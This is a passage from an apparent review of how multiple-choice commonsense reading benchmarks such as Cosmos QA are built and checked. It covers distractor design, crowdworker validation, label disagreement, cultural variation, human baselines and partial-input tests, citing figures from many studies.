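Later language models have the same difficulty. Tam and colleagues tested 28 of them on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and found that accuracy typically fell by 30–50% when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores changed little when the phrase replaced a distractor. The drop was smallest in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer and see that it's missing, and largest in subjects such as business ethics, where it has to compare the options with one another. Commonsense inference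 is more like business ethics in this respect.

Training can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on questions that used the phrase. In the version that did best when the phrase was correct, accuracy on those questions rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its accuracy when the phrase was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so part of the gain came from choosing the phrase more often.

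In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no valid option remained, with a penalty for choosing one anyway. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did 20.7% of the time. The rates were almost as high on questions that each model had consistently answered correctly in their original form, so the errors weren't mainly due to a lack of knowledge.

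In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used QuALITY's questions about passages, which are closer to those in Cosmos QA. They removed the correct answer from some questions and added "none of these" to all of them. Eleven models chose a wrong option for 10–56% of the questions whose correct answer had been removed, and wrongly chose "none of these" for 9–27% of the others. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest of the eleven, had error rates of 10% and 18%. The models answered without extended reasoning, which probably raised their error rates.

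Knowing when to reject every option is useful, and these studies measure it deliberately. Cosmos QA mixes it into a score meant to measure inference. The 2,369 easy questions would have been better used as a separate set of questions that test this ability, with its own score.

### Wrong answers that reveal the mistake

The rules for Cosmos QA deal with how a wrong answer is worded and leave its content to the writer. Berzak and colleagues specified the content. In their method, STARC, every question has four options with fixed roles:

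- **A** is correct. It depends on a particular part of the passage, the *critical span*, but normally doesn't repeat its wording.
- **B** is a plausible misunderstanding of the critical span.
- **C** refers to a different part of the passage, the *distractor span*, which doesn't answer the question.
- **D** sounds plausible in general but has no support in the passage.

One passage is about Bolivia, which has won an exemption from a 1961 drugs convention so that its indigenous people can chew coca leaves. The passage describes the convention as the framework that governs international drugs policy, and the question is what the convention's purpose was. Option A, the right answer, is to regulate international policy on drugs. Option B is to discuss whether Bolivia's indigenous people should be allowed to chew coca leaves, which confuses the convention with the dispute over it. Option C is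 to discuss the legal status of Bolivia's constitution, which the passage mentions for another reason. Option D is to negotiate the extradition of drug traffickers, which a drugs convention might well do.

The answers in the four roles also share different numbers of content words with the passage. In the original wording, A shares three, B six, C two and D none, so choosing the answer with the most or least overlap would not find the correct one. Berzak and colleagues used the method to build OneStopQA, which has 486 questions on paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles, each written at three levels of difficulty. The sliding window scored 26.7% on it. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) found that 38% of the content words in OneStopQA's questions occur in the passage, compared with 49% in SQuAD's.

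The style guidelines are more precise than those for Cosmos QA. The four options should all be phrased similarly or all be phrased differently. If one stands out, it should be A, B, C and D equally often across the dataset. Option B shouldn't just be the opposite of A, since two opposites suggest that one of them is correct. Average lengths range from 6.9 words for D to 8.1 for C, and the correct answer averages 7.2.

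Because each distractor has a known relation to the passage, researchers can check whether it works as intended. Berzak and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with different parts of the items missing. It scored 86.0% with everything present, 87.3% with only the critical span, and 41.1% without the critical span, which was not much better than its 37.2% with no passage. With only the critical span, it almost never chose C or D. The method also shows what kind of mistake a reader makes. When people and RoBERTa were wrong, both chose B most often, then C, then D, the order Berzak and colleagues intended.

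OneStopQA does worse than RACE at preventing models from answering without the question. When Berzak and colleagues hid the question, RoBERTa still scored 68.8% on OneStopQA, compared with 60.8% on RACE. They suggest this is because the correct answer in OneStopQA is always stated in the passage or follows directly from it, so a model can look for the option that the text supports.

STARC also avoids questions that require speculation or much outside knowledge, which excludes most Cosmos QA questions. Its answer roles would need some changes for commonsense inference, but B seems worth keeping. It could be a conclusion drawn from the right event but contradicted by another detail, rather than a misreading of a sentence. Labour is the greater obstacle, because an annotator and a reviewer revised OneStopQA's questions over several rounds, which workers paid for three minutes per passage couldn't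 have done.

### Right answers to a different question

People seem to write differently when they are making something up to be wrong. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *Social IQA*, avoided this by collecting some of their wrong answers from workers who were trying to be right. Social IQa has 37,588 questions about everyday social situations, each with three options, and the procedure for one of them was as follows:

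1. A worker received a short event from ATOMIC and expanded it into a situation: Alex spilled the food she had just prepared, and it made a huge mess.
2. The worker adapted a suggested question, such as what Alex will want to do next, and wrote two correct answers, such as "mop up". The same worker also wrote two incorrect answers in the usual way.
3. In a separate task, workers saw the same situation with a different question: what did Alex need to do *before* this? They wrote two correct answers, such as "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat".
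4. These became wrong answers to the first question. That gave four wrong answers, and the researchers kept the two that followed least from the correct one.

Sap and colleagues call the answers from the third step *question-switching answers*. They compared the style of these answers with that of the correct ones, using a dictionary that rates words for how positive, intense and dominant they sound. The average differences were at most a tenth of a standard deviation. Handwritten wrong answers differed from correct ones much more in how positive and dominant they sounded. In the finished dataset, correct answers averaged 3.65 tokens and incorrect answers averaged 3.58.

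The options still contained clues to the right answer, since BERT scored 45.5% from the options alone, when guessing would give 33.3%. Because the items mix both kinds of wrong answer, this score doesn't show how well switching works by itself. BERT scored 66.0% with the full item and 52.1% without the question, as one would expect if some wrong answers are wrong only for the question asked. In one item, Remy is checking into a hotel, and the question is what Remy will want to do next. BERT chose "arrive at a hotel", which had already happened.

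An answer switched from one question to another may also be correct there, so someone has to check it. Its grammar can also show that it is wrong. In an item about what Kai will want to do next after ordering a product online, one wrong option is "wanted to save money on shipping". It probably answered a question about why Kai did something, and a reader can reject it from the past tense alone. Switching therefore works best between questions whose answers have the same form.

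The method was still in use in 2024, when *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* applied it to a test of social intelligence. Eltahir and colleagues apply a similar idea, *answer pooling*, to existing benchmarks, so no one has to write new options. They take several questions about one passage, put all the options into a single list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20, which lowers the chance of guessing all five correctly from about one in 1,000 to about one in 1.9 million.

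Pooling also shows how much models gain from eliminating weak distractors. On QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3% when the options were pooled, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Qwen had evidently answered many questions by rejecting the other three options. As a check, Eltahir and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with correct answers to questions about *other* passages. Every text model then scored at least as well as it had on ordinary multiple choice. A correct answer to another question makes a good distractor only if it comes from the same passage. Cosmos QA has too few questions per passage for much pooling, but QuAIL has enough.

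### Plausible endings, and a question to choose between them

Ashida and Sugawara went further in *Possible Stories*, where every option is plausible. Their passages are the first four sentences of five-sentence stories. In one, Cindy plants vegetables, knows hungry groundhogs are nearby, and puts up a short fence. In the original ending, the groundhogs climb over it and eat her seedlings.

For Ashida and Sugawara's benchmark, three or four workers each wrote two alternative endings for a story, and the researchers chose three to go with the original. If the four endings were too similar, nobody could write a question that only one of them would answer, but if they were too different, a model might find the answer by comparing topics. In a pilot with ten stories, the researchers tried six levels of variety and chose the second highest. Two workers who had written good endings then each wrote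 two questions about the same four endings, with a different answer for each question.

One question about Cindy's garden is which ending is most likely if there were other hungry animals. The answer is that the fence kept the ground animals out, but something was still eating her vegetables. Another question is which outcome would be best for her crops, and the answer is that no groundhogs got in and she had a good harvest. Each ending is right for one question and wrong for the other, so you can't tell whether it is correct from its length, style or vocabulary alone.

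Ashida and Sugawara measured the effect with *partial-input tests*, which hide the passage, the question or both. They fine-tuned the same large DeBERTa model separately for each dataset and each kind of input. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 25% on every test.

| Dataset | Options only | Question hidden | Passage hidden | Full item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | 57.2 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 87.8 |
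| RACE | 46.6 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 87.9 |
| QuAIL | 39.6 | 58.3 | 51.8 | 81.7 |
| Possible Stories | 29.1 | 33.4 | 86.4 | 88.5 |

The options alone give almost no clue to the right answer in Possible Stories. Of the four benchmarks, Cosmos QA has the options that give away the most, despite the advice about length and style. The "none of the above" option is part of the reason, but ruling it out raises the accuracy of guessing only to about 29%, so most of the remaining 28 points must come from the answers that workers wrote.

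Ashida and Sugawara also counted the individual words that predict whether an option is correct. After a strict statistical correction, they found 84 in Cosmos QA and none in their own dataset, Possible Stories. The accuracy figures are better evidence than this comparison, which favors Possible Stories because Cosmos QA has over seven times as many training questions and weak patterns are easier to detect in a larger sample.

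The same table shows a serious weakness in Possible Stories. Without the passage, the model scored 86.4%, only two points less than with it. Sharing the endings between questions removed the cues in the options, but readers can still match a question to the right ending without the story. For example, someone who hasn't read about Cindy can tell that a good harvest is the best outcome for her crops. One worker told the researchers that it was practically impossible to write questions that needed the passage, except for small children.

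This makes Possible Stories a poor test of contextual inference as it stands, although its way of collecting options is the most successful of those described here. Writers could keep the shared endings and ask questions that depend on a detail of the story, such as which ending is most likely if Cindy had built the fence twice as high. Someone who hasn't read the story doesn't know that the fence was short or what it was meant to keep out. But the endings mention groundhogs and a fence, so even with this question they would give away some of the story.

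## Checking items with other people

Writers know which answer they had in mind, so they can easily miss that another option is just as good. Benchmark builders therefore rely on *validation*, in which people who did not write an item answer and judge it. For Cosmos QA, three workers checked each item, for ten cents apiece.

### Five questions about each item

The checkers received a passage, a question and four answers. Huang and colleagues asked them to decide, in this order:

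1. whether the passage was inappropriate or nonsensical
2. whether the question was nonsensical or had nothing to do with the passage
3. whether they could tell which answer was the most plausible
4. if so, whether that answer required common sense
5. if so, whether a reader could find it without looking at the passage

An item passed if at least two of the three checkers picked the intended answer and all three found the passage, question and answers satisfactory. This left 33,219 items, plus the 2,369 easy ones that became "none of the above" questions. Huang and colleagues don't report how many items failed.

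At ten cents an item, a checker had to read each item and make five decisions in 24 seconds to match the writers' pay of $14.80 an hour. An average item has about 113 words, which take roughly 32 seconds to read. Checkers could save some reading if they saw several items on the same passage, but otherwise they must have either skimmed or earned less than the writers.

The rule about picking the intended answer is also fairly lenient. If a fraction *p* of all possible checkers would pick that answer, the chance that at least two out of three do so is

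3*p*² − 2*p*³

The chance that an item passes this part of the check is 90% when *p* is 0.8, 50% when *p* is 0.5, and 35% when *p* is 0.4. An item whose gold answer 60% of people would reject thus has about one chance in three of passing. Requiring four out of five checkers to agree would cut that chance to 9%, but it would also remove 26% of the items that 80% of people answer as intended.

For QuALITY, Pang and colleagues had three readers answer each training question and five answer each development or test question, where a mistake does more harm. They also asked readers whether one option was the most correct, two or more were equally correct, or the question was unclear, whereas Cosmos QA's checkers could flag a problem only by saying that they couldn't determine the answer. For 88.4% of QuALITY's 7,620 questions, a majority of readers chose the same answer and a majority considered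 the question clear. The majority's answer became the gold answer even if the writer had marked a different one, which happened for about 4% of the questions.

### Whether a reader needed the passage

The fifth question in the Cosmos QA check is hard to answer well because people have to imagine not knowing something they have just read. Someone who has read about the blogger who needs help getting dressed can't easily tell how much of their confidence in "a physical disability" came from the passage and how much from the question and options. They may think the answer would be obvious without the passage when it was the passage that made it obvious, or they may credit the passage with an inference they could have made from the question alone.

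QuALITY's readers had similar trouble agreeing on how much of the article a person needed to answer each question. They rated this after answering, on a scale from a sentence or two to most of the text. Their agreement on these ratings was close to chance (a median Krippendorff's α of 0.12), although they agreed well on the answers themselves (0.71).

Pang and colleagues also ran a test with a time limit. Five other workers first read the question and options without the article, then had 40 seconds to skim the article or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer. Pang and colleagues labelled a question HARD if most of these workers answered it wrongly, which was the case for 49.9% of the final dataset. The earlier ratings barely predicted which questions were HARD. Readers with unlimited time had said that 26.1% of the HARD questions needed at least a third of the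 article, compared with 21.7% of the others. A single sentence can be hard to find in an article of 5,000 tokens, so the two measures aren't equivalent, but the difference would probably be larger if people could judge how much text they had needed.

Questions that are hard under a time limit aren't necessarily good. When new readers answered a sample of the questions without a limit, their majority vote matched the gold answer for 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the HARD ones, so some HARD questions are probably hard because their gold answers are debatable.

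A time limit wouldn't work for Cosmos QA, because most people can read a passage in 20 seconds. Its builders could instead have withheld the passage at first. A checker would answer from the question and options alone, then read the passage and answer again. The first answer would show whether the checker needed the passage, without requiring them to imagine they hadn't read it. With four options, three people who are guessing will all be right 1.6% of the time, so rejecting an item when all three first answers are correct would discard few good items. Rejecting it when at least two are correct would discard 16% of them.

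This procedure would probably catch the dressing item and might also catch the hospital patient item, which Huang and colleagues use to show that a reader needs the passage. A question about what would have happened if the staff had done their job properly suggests that something went badly wrong, and only one option says that the woman would have lived. Researchers more often run this kind of test on models, which is cheaper, but a trained model can also use patterns in the wording that people don't notice.

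### When several answers are plausible

The gold answer to a commonsense item may be only the most plausible of several possible options. In the daycare item, Huang and colleagues' model chose the distractor in which the mother leaves her baby at home alone. They acknowledge that both this option and finding a babysitter "could be potentially correct", but prefer the babysitter because leaving a baby alone isn't safe. Most people would agree, but many items have distractors that are closer in plausibility to the gold answer.

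Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, measured how close the competition is. They took 125 items from Social IQa, which has three options per item, and 125 from CommonsenseQA, which has five. People in the United States saw each question with one option at a time and rated how plausible it was on a five-point scale. With five ratings for each of the 1,000 options, this produced 5,000 ratings. These are the averages:

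| Option | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | 3.86 | 4.23 |
| Highest-rated option | 3.98 | 4.33 |
| Second-highest | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Lowest-rated option | 2.12 | 1.43 |

In both Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, the highest-rated option differed from the gold answer in 28 of 125 items (22.4%). Social IQa's original validation was much stricter than CommonsenseQA's, with five people voting on each answer instead of one other person approving it. The extra votes apparently didn't help much, although the benchmarks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect.

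Many of the mismatches in the table also appear to be narrow. Across all items, the highest-rated option scored an average of only 0.12 points above the gold answer in Social IQa and 0.10 in CommonsenseQA. These averages include items where the gold answer was rated highest and the difference is zero, so the lead in the mismatched items averages about half a point. With five raters, two or three people changing their rating by one point would erase a lead of that size. Some of the 22.4% is therefore likely to be chance, and a second group of raters would probably produce a partly different set of mismatches.

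Commonsense questions also seem to be unclear more often than factual ones. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used a language model to look for unclear questions or options and flagged 18.4% of CommonsenseQA but only 2.8% of MMLU, a set of exam questions. The flagged items are candidates for human review, not confirmed faults.

### How much labels vary

Most benchmarks publish one gold answer per item without the votes behind it, so users can't see which items people disagreed about. For *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) collected new votes for 2,000 sentences from ComVE. This dataset pairs plausible statements with implausible ones, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". Each sentence got five labels from Mechanical Turk workers, who saw one sentence at a time and marked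 it plausible or implausible.

All five workers agreed on 1,249 sentences, one disagreed on 497, and two disagreed on 254. In total, 1,005 of the 10,000 labels went against the majority, so a builder who used only one worker per sentence would get a label that differed from the majority's about 10% of the time.

Kejriwal and colleagues then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each group, scoring it first against the workers' majority answers and then against ComVE's official labels.

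| Agreement among workers | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, official labels |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 95% | 95% |
| One disagrees | 90% | 86% |
| Two disagree | 70% | 76% |

The choice of labels changed ChatGPT's score on the disputed sentences by four to six points. But when the three groups are weighted by their share of the 2,000 sentences, the differences cancel out, and ChatGPT scores 90.6% with one set of labels and 90.4% with the other. An overall score can therefore stay almost the same even when the labels for individual items change. Benchmark builders who already have the votes could report accuracy separately for disputed and undisputed items without collecting more data.

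Relabelling had a much larger effect on Social IQa. For *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025), two researchers reviewed all 1,954 items in the benchmark's development set and judged 576 (29.5%) faulty. Of these, 85 had structural faults such as duplicated options or broken grammar, and 130 described implausible behaviour or had unnatural answers. The other 361 (18.5% of the set) had faults of meaning. Some assigned an action to the wrong person, and others were so vague that several options were equally plausible.

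The next table gives the accuracy of five models before and after these items were removed. The last column is calculated from the other two and is accurate to within about three points.

| Model | All 1,954 items | 1,378 clean items | 576 faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | 49% |
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 71% | 79% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | 59% |
| o1 | 80% | 92% | 51% |

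Guessing would score 33%. On the faulty items, o1 did no better than a model with 8 billion parameters, which suggests that these items added little beyond noise to a comparison of strong models. But Mousavi and colleagues used the models' mistakes to find problems in the benchmarks. If the reviewers checked items that models got wrong more closely than the rest, removing the items they judged faulty would raise the models' scores even if the reviewers were often mistaken. A review by people who hadn't seen any model's answers would avoid this.

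Cleaning a benchmark may affect models' scores more than their ranking. Gevers and Daelemans (*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, 2026) tested 23 models on four commonsense benchmarks and on revised versions, including the cleaned Social IQa. The models ranked in mostly the same order on three of the four revisions, including Social IQa. No revision was consistently better than the original at predicting how models would do on other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. However, the models ranged from weak to fairly strong, and a few faulty items are more likely to change the order of models that are nearly equal.

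### Whether a ranking is enough

A good objection to some of this evidence is that a multiple-choice item only requires people to agree on which option is most plausible, not on how plausible each option is. One person may consider a babysitter very likely and another person may consider it only possible, but both will still choose it over leaving the baby alone. Palta and colleagues' raters and the workers who relabelled ComVE saw one option at a time, although ComVE's original task was to choose between two sentences. Someone unsure whether "He drinks apple" is acceptable slang for cider can still tell that "He drinks milk" is more plausible.

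Forced choice removes the disagreement that arises because some people are stricter than others. Kejriwal and colleagues call this *level noise* and measure it as the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels, where each label is 0 or 1. They had six researchers and doctoral students label another set of commonsense questions in four subject areas and two formats. Level noise ranged from 0.02 to 0.16, while their measure of disagreement tied to particular questions ranged from 0.22 to 0.23. Strictness therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement, at least in that group.

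Palta and colleagues tested the reply more directly by also showing people each item with all its options. The majority choice differed from the gold answer in just under 13% of items, compared with 22.4% when people rated options singly, so ranking the options resolved about two fifths of the mismatches. The reply is therefore partly right, since single-option ratings overstate the problem, but it doesn't account for the mismatches that remained. Ranking also can't help when two options are equally plausible, as in some of the items that Mousavi and colleagues removed.

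None of these audits used Cosmos QA. Its passages give readers more context than Social IQa's short descriptions, and that context should rule out some competing answers. But Cosmos QA also has counterfactual questions, where readers have to imagine events that the passage doesn't describe.

### Whose common sense

The most plausible answer can also depend on where the reader lives. Cosmos QA's writers came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Huang and colleagues say they followed "the same criterion" for the checkers, so the checkers probably came from those countries too. If writers and checkers share an assumption that people elsewhere don't, validation won't reveal it. For example, readers in a place where parents often take small children to work might choose that option in the daycare item.

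People disagree about common sense even within one pool of online workers. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) collected ratings of 4,407 statements from 2,046 people on Mechanical Turk, with about 23 people rating each statement. Twelve of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. Many statements were much less controversial, and a saying without context leaves more room for disagreement than a question about a passage.

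The people in this study also said whether they thought most others would agree. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) similarly asked its checkers whether they personally accepted an answer and whether most adults would agree with that judgment. The second question is useful because a checker can disagree with an answer and still recognise it as the usual view. However, checkers may not know what is usual in other countries.

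Everyday practices can vary widely within a country. For *Common to Whom?* (2026), Madhusudan, More and colleagues put 611 questions about subjects such as food, festivals and transport to five people from each of five regions of India. They recorded an answer for a region if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an answer for 132 questions, and the answers were the same for only 52 of these (39.4%). The usual gift for new parents, for example, was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes in the east and west.

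That figure is too low to apply to a test like Cosmos QA. Madhusudan and colleagues deliberately asked about customs, and they counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Five people are also a small sample for a region of hundreds of millions. The questions in Cosmos QA are mostly about motives, causes and consequences, which probably vary less than gifts do.

*Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (2024) is closer to the question because it used items from existing benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. Its first author, who is Ghanaian, selected 200 items whose gold answers Ghanaians seemed likely to reject. The researchers then rewrote the items to make the setting clearly Ghanaian or American. Someone familiar with another culture can evidently find many doubtful gold answers in these benchmarks, but a sample chosen this way can't show how common they are.

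People are also fairly good at reasoning about unfamiliar places when they have some context. In *Broaden the Vision* (2021), workers from the United Kingdom and the United States answered commonsense questions about images from different parts of the world. They were right 87.93% of the time on East Asian images, about 8 points lower than on Western ones, while the gap for two models was 17 to 19 points. The human gap is imprecise because there were only 40 questions per region, but it suggests that an image can give outsiders much of the context they need, and a blog post may do the same for a reader from another country.

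Checkers from three English-speaking countries are a reasonable choice for Cosmos QA, since they probably resemble many of the bloggers. But the result is the common sense of a particular group, so "human common sense" is too broad a name for it. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a shared test for research teams, avoids this problem by naming the group in advance. Each question is about a particular country or region, the four options come from different places, and the correct option is the one that received the most votes from people in the place the question is about. Builders of passage-based tests could similarly record where each checker lives and report which gold answers differ between groups.

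### The human baseline

Researchers compare model scores with a *human baseline*, which is the accuracy of people on a sample of items. For Cosmos QA, Huang and colleagues took 200 random items from the test set and asked three workers to choose the most plausible answer to each. The majority vote was right on 188 items, a baseline of 94.0%.

With 200 items, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 200) = 0.033

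or about three points either way. A model that scores 92% or 96% may be no worse or better than the workers. At ten cents per answer, the baseline cost $60. About 2,200 items would have reduced the margin to one point for around $650, a small sum next to the cost of writing the dataset.

The majority vote also makes the figure higher than a typical person's score. If each worker is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are right is again 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This equals 94% when *p* is about 0.85, so the typical worker could have scored only 85%. Voting can't correct mistakes that everyone makes, such as rejecting a gold answer that is wrong. If all the mistakes were of that kind, a single worker would also score 94%. The typical worker's score is presumably between 85% and 94%, and Huang and colleagues could have reported it from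 the answers they already had.

The selection of items also raised the baseline. Every ordinary item had already passed a check in which at least two of three similar workers picked the gold answer, so items on which people tend to disagree with that answer were less likely to be in the test. The 94.0% is useful evidence that a new group of workers usually reproduces the labels, but it isn't an independent measure of how well people draw inferences from blogs. QuALITY's baseline of 93.5% has the same limitation, since it is also a majority vote of three new people on questions that had passed validation, 367 in this case.

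The "none of the above" items are an exception, because checkers approved them with a different correct answer and nobody rechecked them after the change. They make up 8.4% of the test set, or about 17 of the 200 items in the baseline. If the workers missed half of these, those would be most of their 12 mistakes.

A human baseline also applies only to the items people were tested on. Mousavi and colleagues describe o1's 92% on the clean part of Social IQa as better than human accuracy, but the 87% human figure comes from the full development set, which includes the faulty items. People would probably score higher on the clean items too.

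Nguyen and colleagues object to using any single figure for human performance because people vary so much, so they compare each model with the whole range of individual scores. Doing this for Cosmos QA would require many more answers from each worker, since a score based on a handful of items is a poor estimate of one person's accuracy. Even the average individual score would be a fairer reference than the majority vote, because a vote can correct individual mistakes, while a model usually answers each question only once.

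## Testing whether the answer can be guessed without the passage or the question

Validation shows whether people agree on an answer, but it does not reliably show whether they needed the passage to find it. A partial-input test measures this directly by hiding the passage, the question or both and comparing accuracy with chance. Researchers can train a model on thousands of items with the same part missing, so that it learns any patterns in the rest, or ask a general language model to answer the incomplete items.

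### Pupils without the text

The test is older than language models. Education researchers have been giving pupils comprehension questions without the text since at least the 1960s, and pupils often did better than chance. A question is *passage-dependent* if pupils need the text to answer it. One simple way to measure this, allowing for guessing, is

*D* = (*p* − *q*) / (*p* − *c*)

Here *p* is accuracy with the passage, *q* is accuracy without it, and *c* is chance. If pupils score 80% with the passage and 45% without it on four-option questions, *D* is (80 − 45)/(80 − 25), or 0.64. A value of 1 means pupils do no better than chance without the passage, and 0 means the passage makes no difference to their accuracy.

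Researchers have proposed several such indices. The dissertation *The Relationship of Passage Independent and Passage Dependent Test Items* used four of them to rank the 60 items of a standardised reading test that 71 fifth-grade pupils had answered without the passages. Its hypothesis was that items that don't need the passage could introduce cultural bias, presumably because pupils answer them from background knowledge that some groups are more likely to have. Commonsense items could introduce the same bias.

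The best-known dispute concerned the SAT, the American college admission test. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply to critics published in *Psychological Science*, students answered many reading questions on the test correctly without the passages, and those who did well without them also tended to do well with them. The researchers concluded that much of what the test measured had little to do with comprehension, but their critics, Freedle and Kostin, disagreed. The correlation doesn't show which side is right, because good readers may also be good at reasoning from incomplete evidence.

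*Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* describes how strong students at eight secondary schools answered reading questions without the passages. The questions were like those planned for the 1994 SAT. The students most often said that they had chosen answers consistent with the other questions or had worked out the main theme of the missing passage. Comparing questions helps little in Cosmos QA, where most passages have only one or two, but language models have also been found to reconstruct missing text.

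Despite this history, test makers don't always run the check. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* notes that researchers have called for it without persuading everyone to adopt it.

### From schools to datasets

Partial-input tests became a standard check for machine reading after Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied them to five popular datasets. They kept the models unchanged and altered the data. To remove the question, they paired each passage with a random question. To remove the passage, they replaced it with gibberish that still contained the candidate answers. The table gives some of their results as percentages. Each row comes from a different model, so results can be compared only within a row.

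| Dataset | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The Children's Book Test shows a model 20 sentences from a story and asks for a word missing from the 21st. The story didn't help models predict missing prepositions, which makes sense because the sentence itself usually shows whether "in" or "under" fits. Who-did-What asks for the name missing from a news sentence, given a second article about the same events. A model could pick the right name more than half the time without seeing the sentence. CNN is similar but replaces the names with codes, and Kaushik and Lipton suggest that this stops models from using what they have learned about particular people.

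SQuAD did best on these tests, and Kaushik and Lipton credit its careful design. Its answer format also helped, because a model has to copy a span from the passage, whereas a multiple-choice test gives it a short list of options to compare.

Kaushik and Lipton recommended that every paper introducing a dataset or a new model report how well models do when given only the passage or only the question. Otherwise, a model that seems better at connecting questions with passages might only be better at answering from one of them alone. They also worried that reviewers would reward researchers for leaving out unflattering results.

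### Cosmos QA with parts missing

Huang and colleagues did report them a year later. They fine-tuned BERT separately on each kind of incomplete item. The last column shows the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that remained. For example, the share for items without a question is (64.5 − 25) / (67.1 − 25).

| What BERT saw | Test accuracy | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 67.1% | 100% |
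| Passage and options | 64.5% | 94% |
| Question and options | 55.9% | 73% |
| Options only | 40.3% | 36% |

A guesser who rules out "none of the above" gets 28% instead of 25%. Using 28% as the baseline gives shares of 93%, 71% and 31%, so the conclusions stay the same.

These results weaken the claim that a reader needs the passage. By the formula above, Cosmos QA's passage dependence for BERT is only 0.27. Assuming that BERT guessed at random on the items it couldn't answer, it could answer about 56% of them with the full item and 41% without the passage, so 0.27 doesn't mean that 73% of the items can be answered without the passage. Even 41% is high for a dataset whose builders had already set aside the items that a checker considered too easy. Either the checkers couldn't tell when the passage was unnecessary or BERT had learned patterns that people don't notice, and probably both are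 true.

Huang and colleagues say little about this figure. They concentrate on the effect of removing the question, which lowered the score by only 2.6 points, and attribute the small drop to the questions being uniform and therefore guessable. In the headache item, for example, the words "would have" in the options show that the question is counterfactual, and the chat with friends is the only event in the passage that is likely to matter.

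The figures support this explanation. Adding the passage to the options gained 24.2 points, adding the question gained 15.6, and adding both gained 26.8. If the passage and the question gave the model separate information, adding both might have gained about 40. Much of the information in the question is apparently already in the passage and options. Some distractors may also be wrong for any sensible question about the passage, in which case a model can reject them without guessing the question.

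In Ashida and Sugawara's later experiment, DeBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, kept 76% of its above-chance accuracy without the passage, close to BERT's 73%, but only 55% without the question. Oddly, it scored about five points lower than BERT without the question, possibly because of differences in training. Results from both models therefore support the finding that many items don't need the passage, but only BERT's support the finding that the question hardly matters.

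### What a correct guess can mean

A model that answers without the passage may be using a writing cue, such as a word that is common in distractors. It may also be choosing the most plausible option from general knowledge, as a person would in the item about the blogger who needs help getting dressed, or it may be reconstructing the missing text. Only the first has nothing to do with common sense, but all three are problems for a test of contextual inference, and they need different repairs. A builder can remove a cue by rewording the options, whereas an item that can be answered from general knowledge needs a different question or a passage that changes the answer.

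A successful partial-input test also proves only that a cue exists, not that models use it when they have the whole item. A model might rely on a cue only when it has nothing better. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this distinction in applying such tests to benchmarks where a model has to find the error in the record of an AI agent's failed attempt. On these benchmarks, researchers can check whether a model uses a cue by moving the cue while leaving the error where it is. If the model changes its answer, the cue must be the reason.

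*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses a related approach by Srikanth and Rudinger, who used altered examples to check whether models trained on full items ignore part of them. The same approach would suit Cosmos QA. If the passage in the daycare item also mentioned that the mother's hospital lets nurses bring their babies to work, taking the baby to work would become a better answer than looking for a babysitter, even though the question and options stayed the same. A model that ignores the passage would give the same answer to both versions and get at most one right. Writing a second passage for every item would be expensive, but a few hundred pairs would show how much a model's score depends on the passage.

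### Cues that a partial-input test misses

A low score on incomplete items doesn't prove that a dataset is sound either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They designed a version with one code word in each sentence:

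| Correct label | Code words (first sentence + second sentence) |
|---|---|
| Follows | A+B, C+D, E+F |
| Contradicts | A+F, C+B, E+D |
| Neither | A+D, C+F, E+B |

Each code word occurs once with each label, so a model that sees only one code word, such as A, can't tell which label is right. A model that sees both sentences can look up the pair and get every answer right without understanding either sentence. This dataset would pass a partial-input test, although it is worthless as a measure of understanding.

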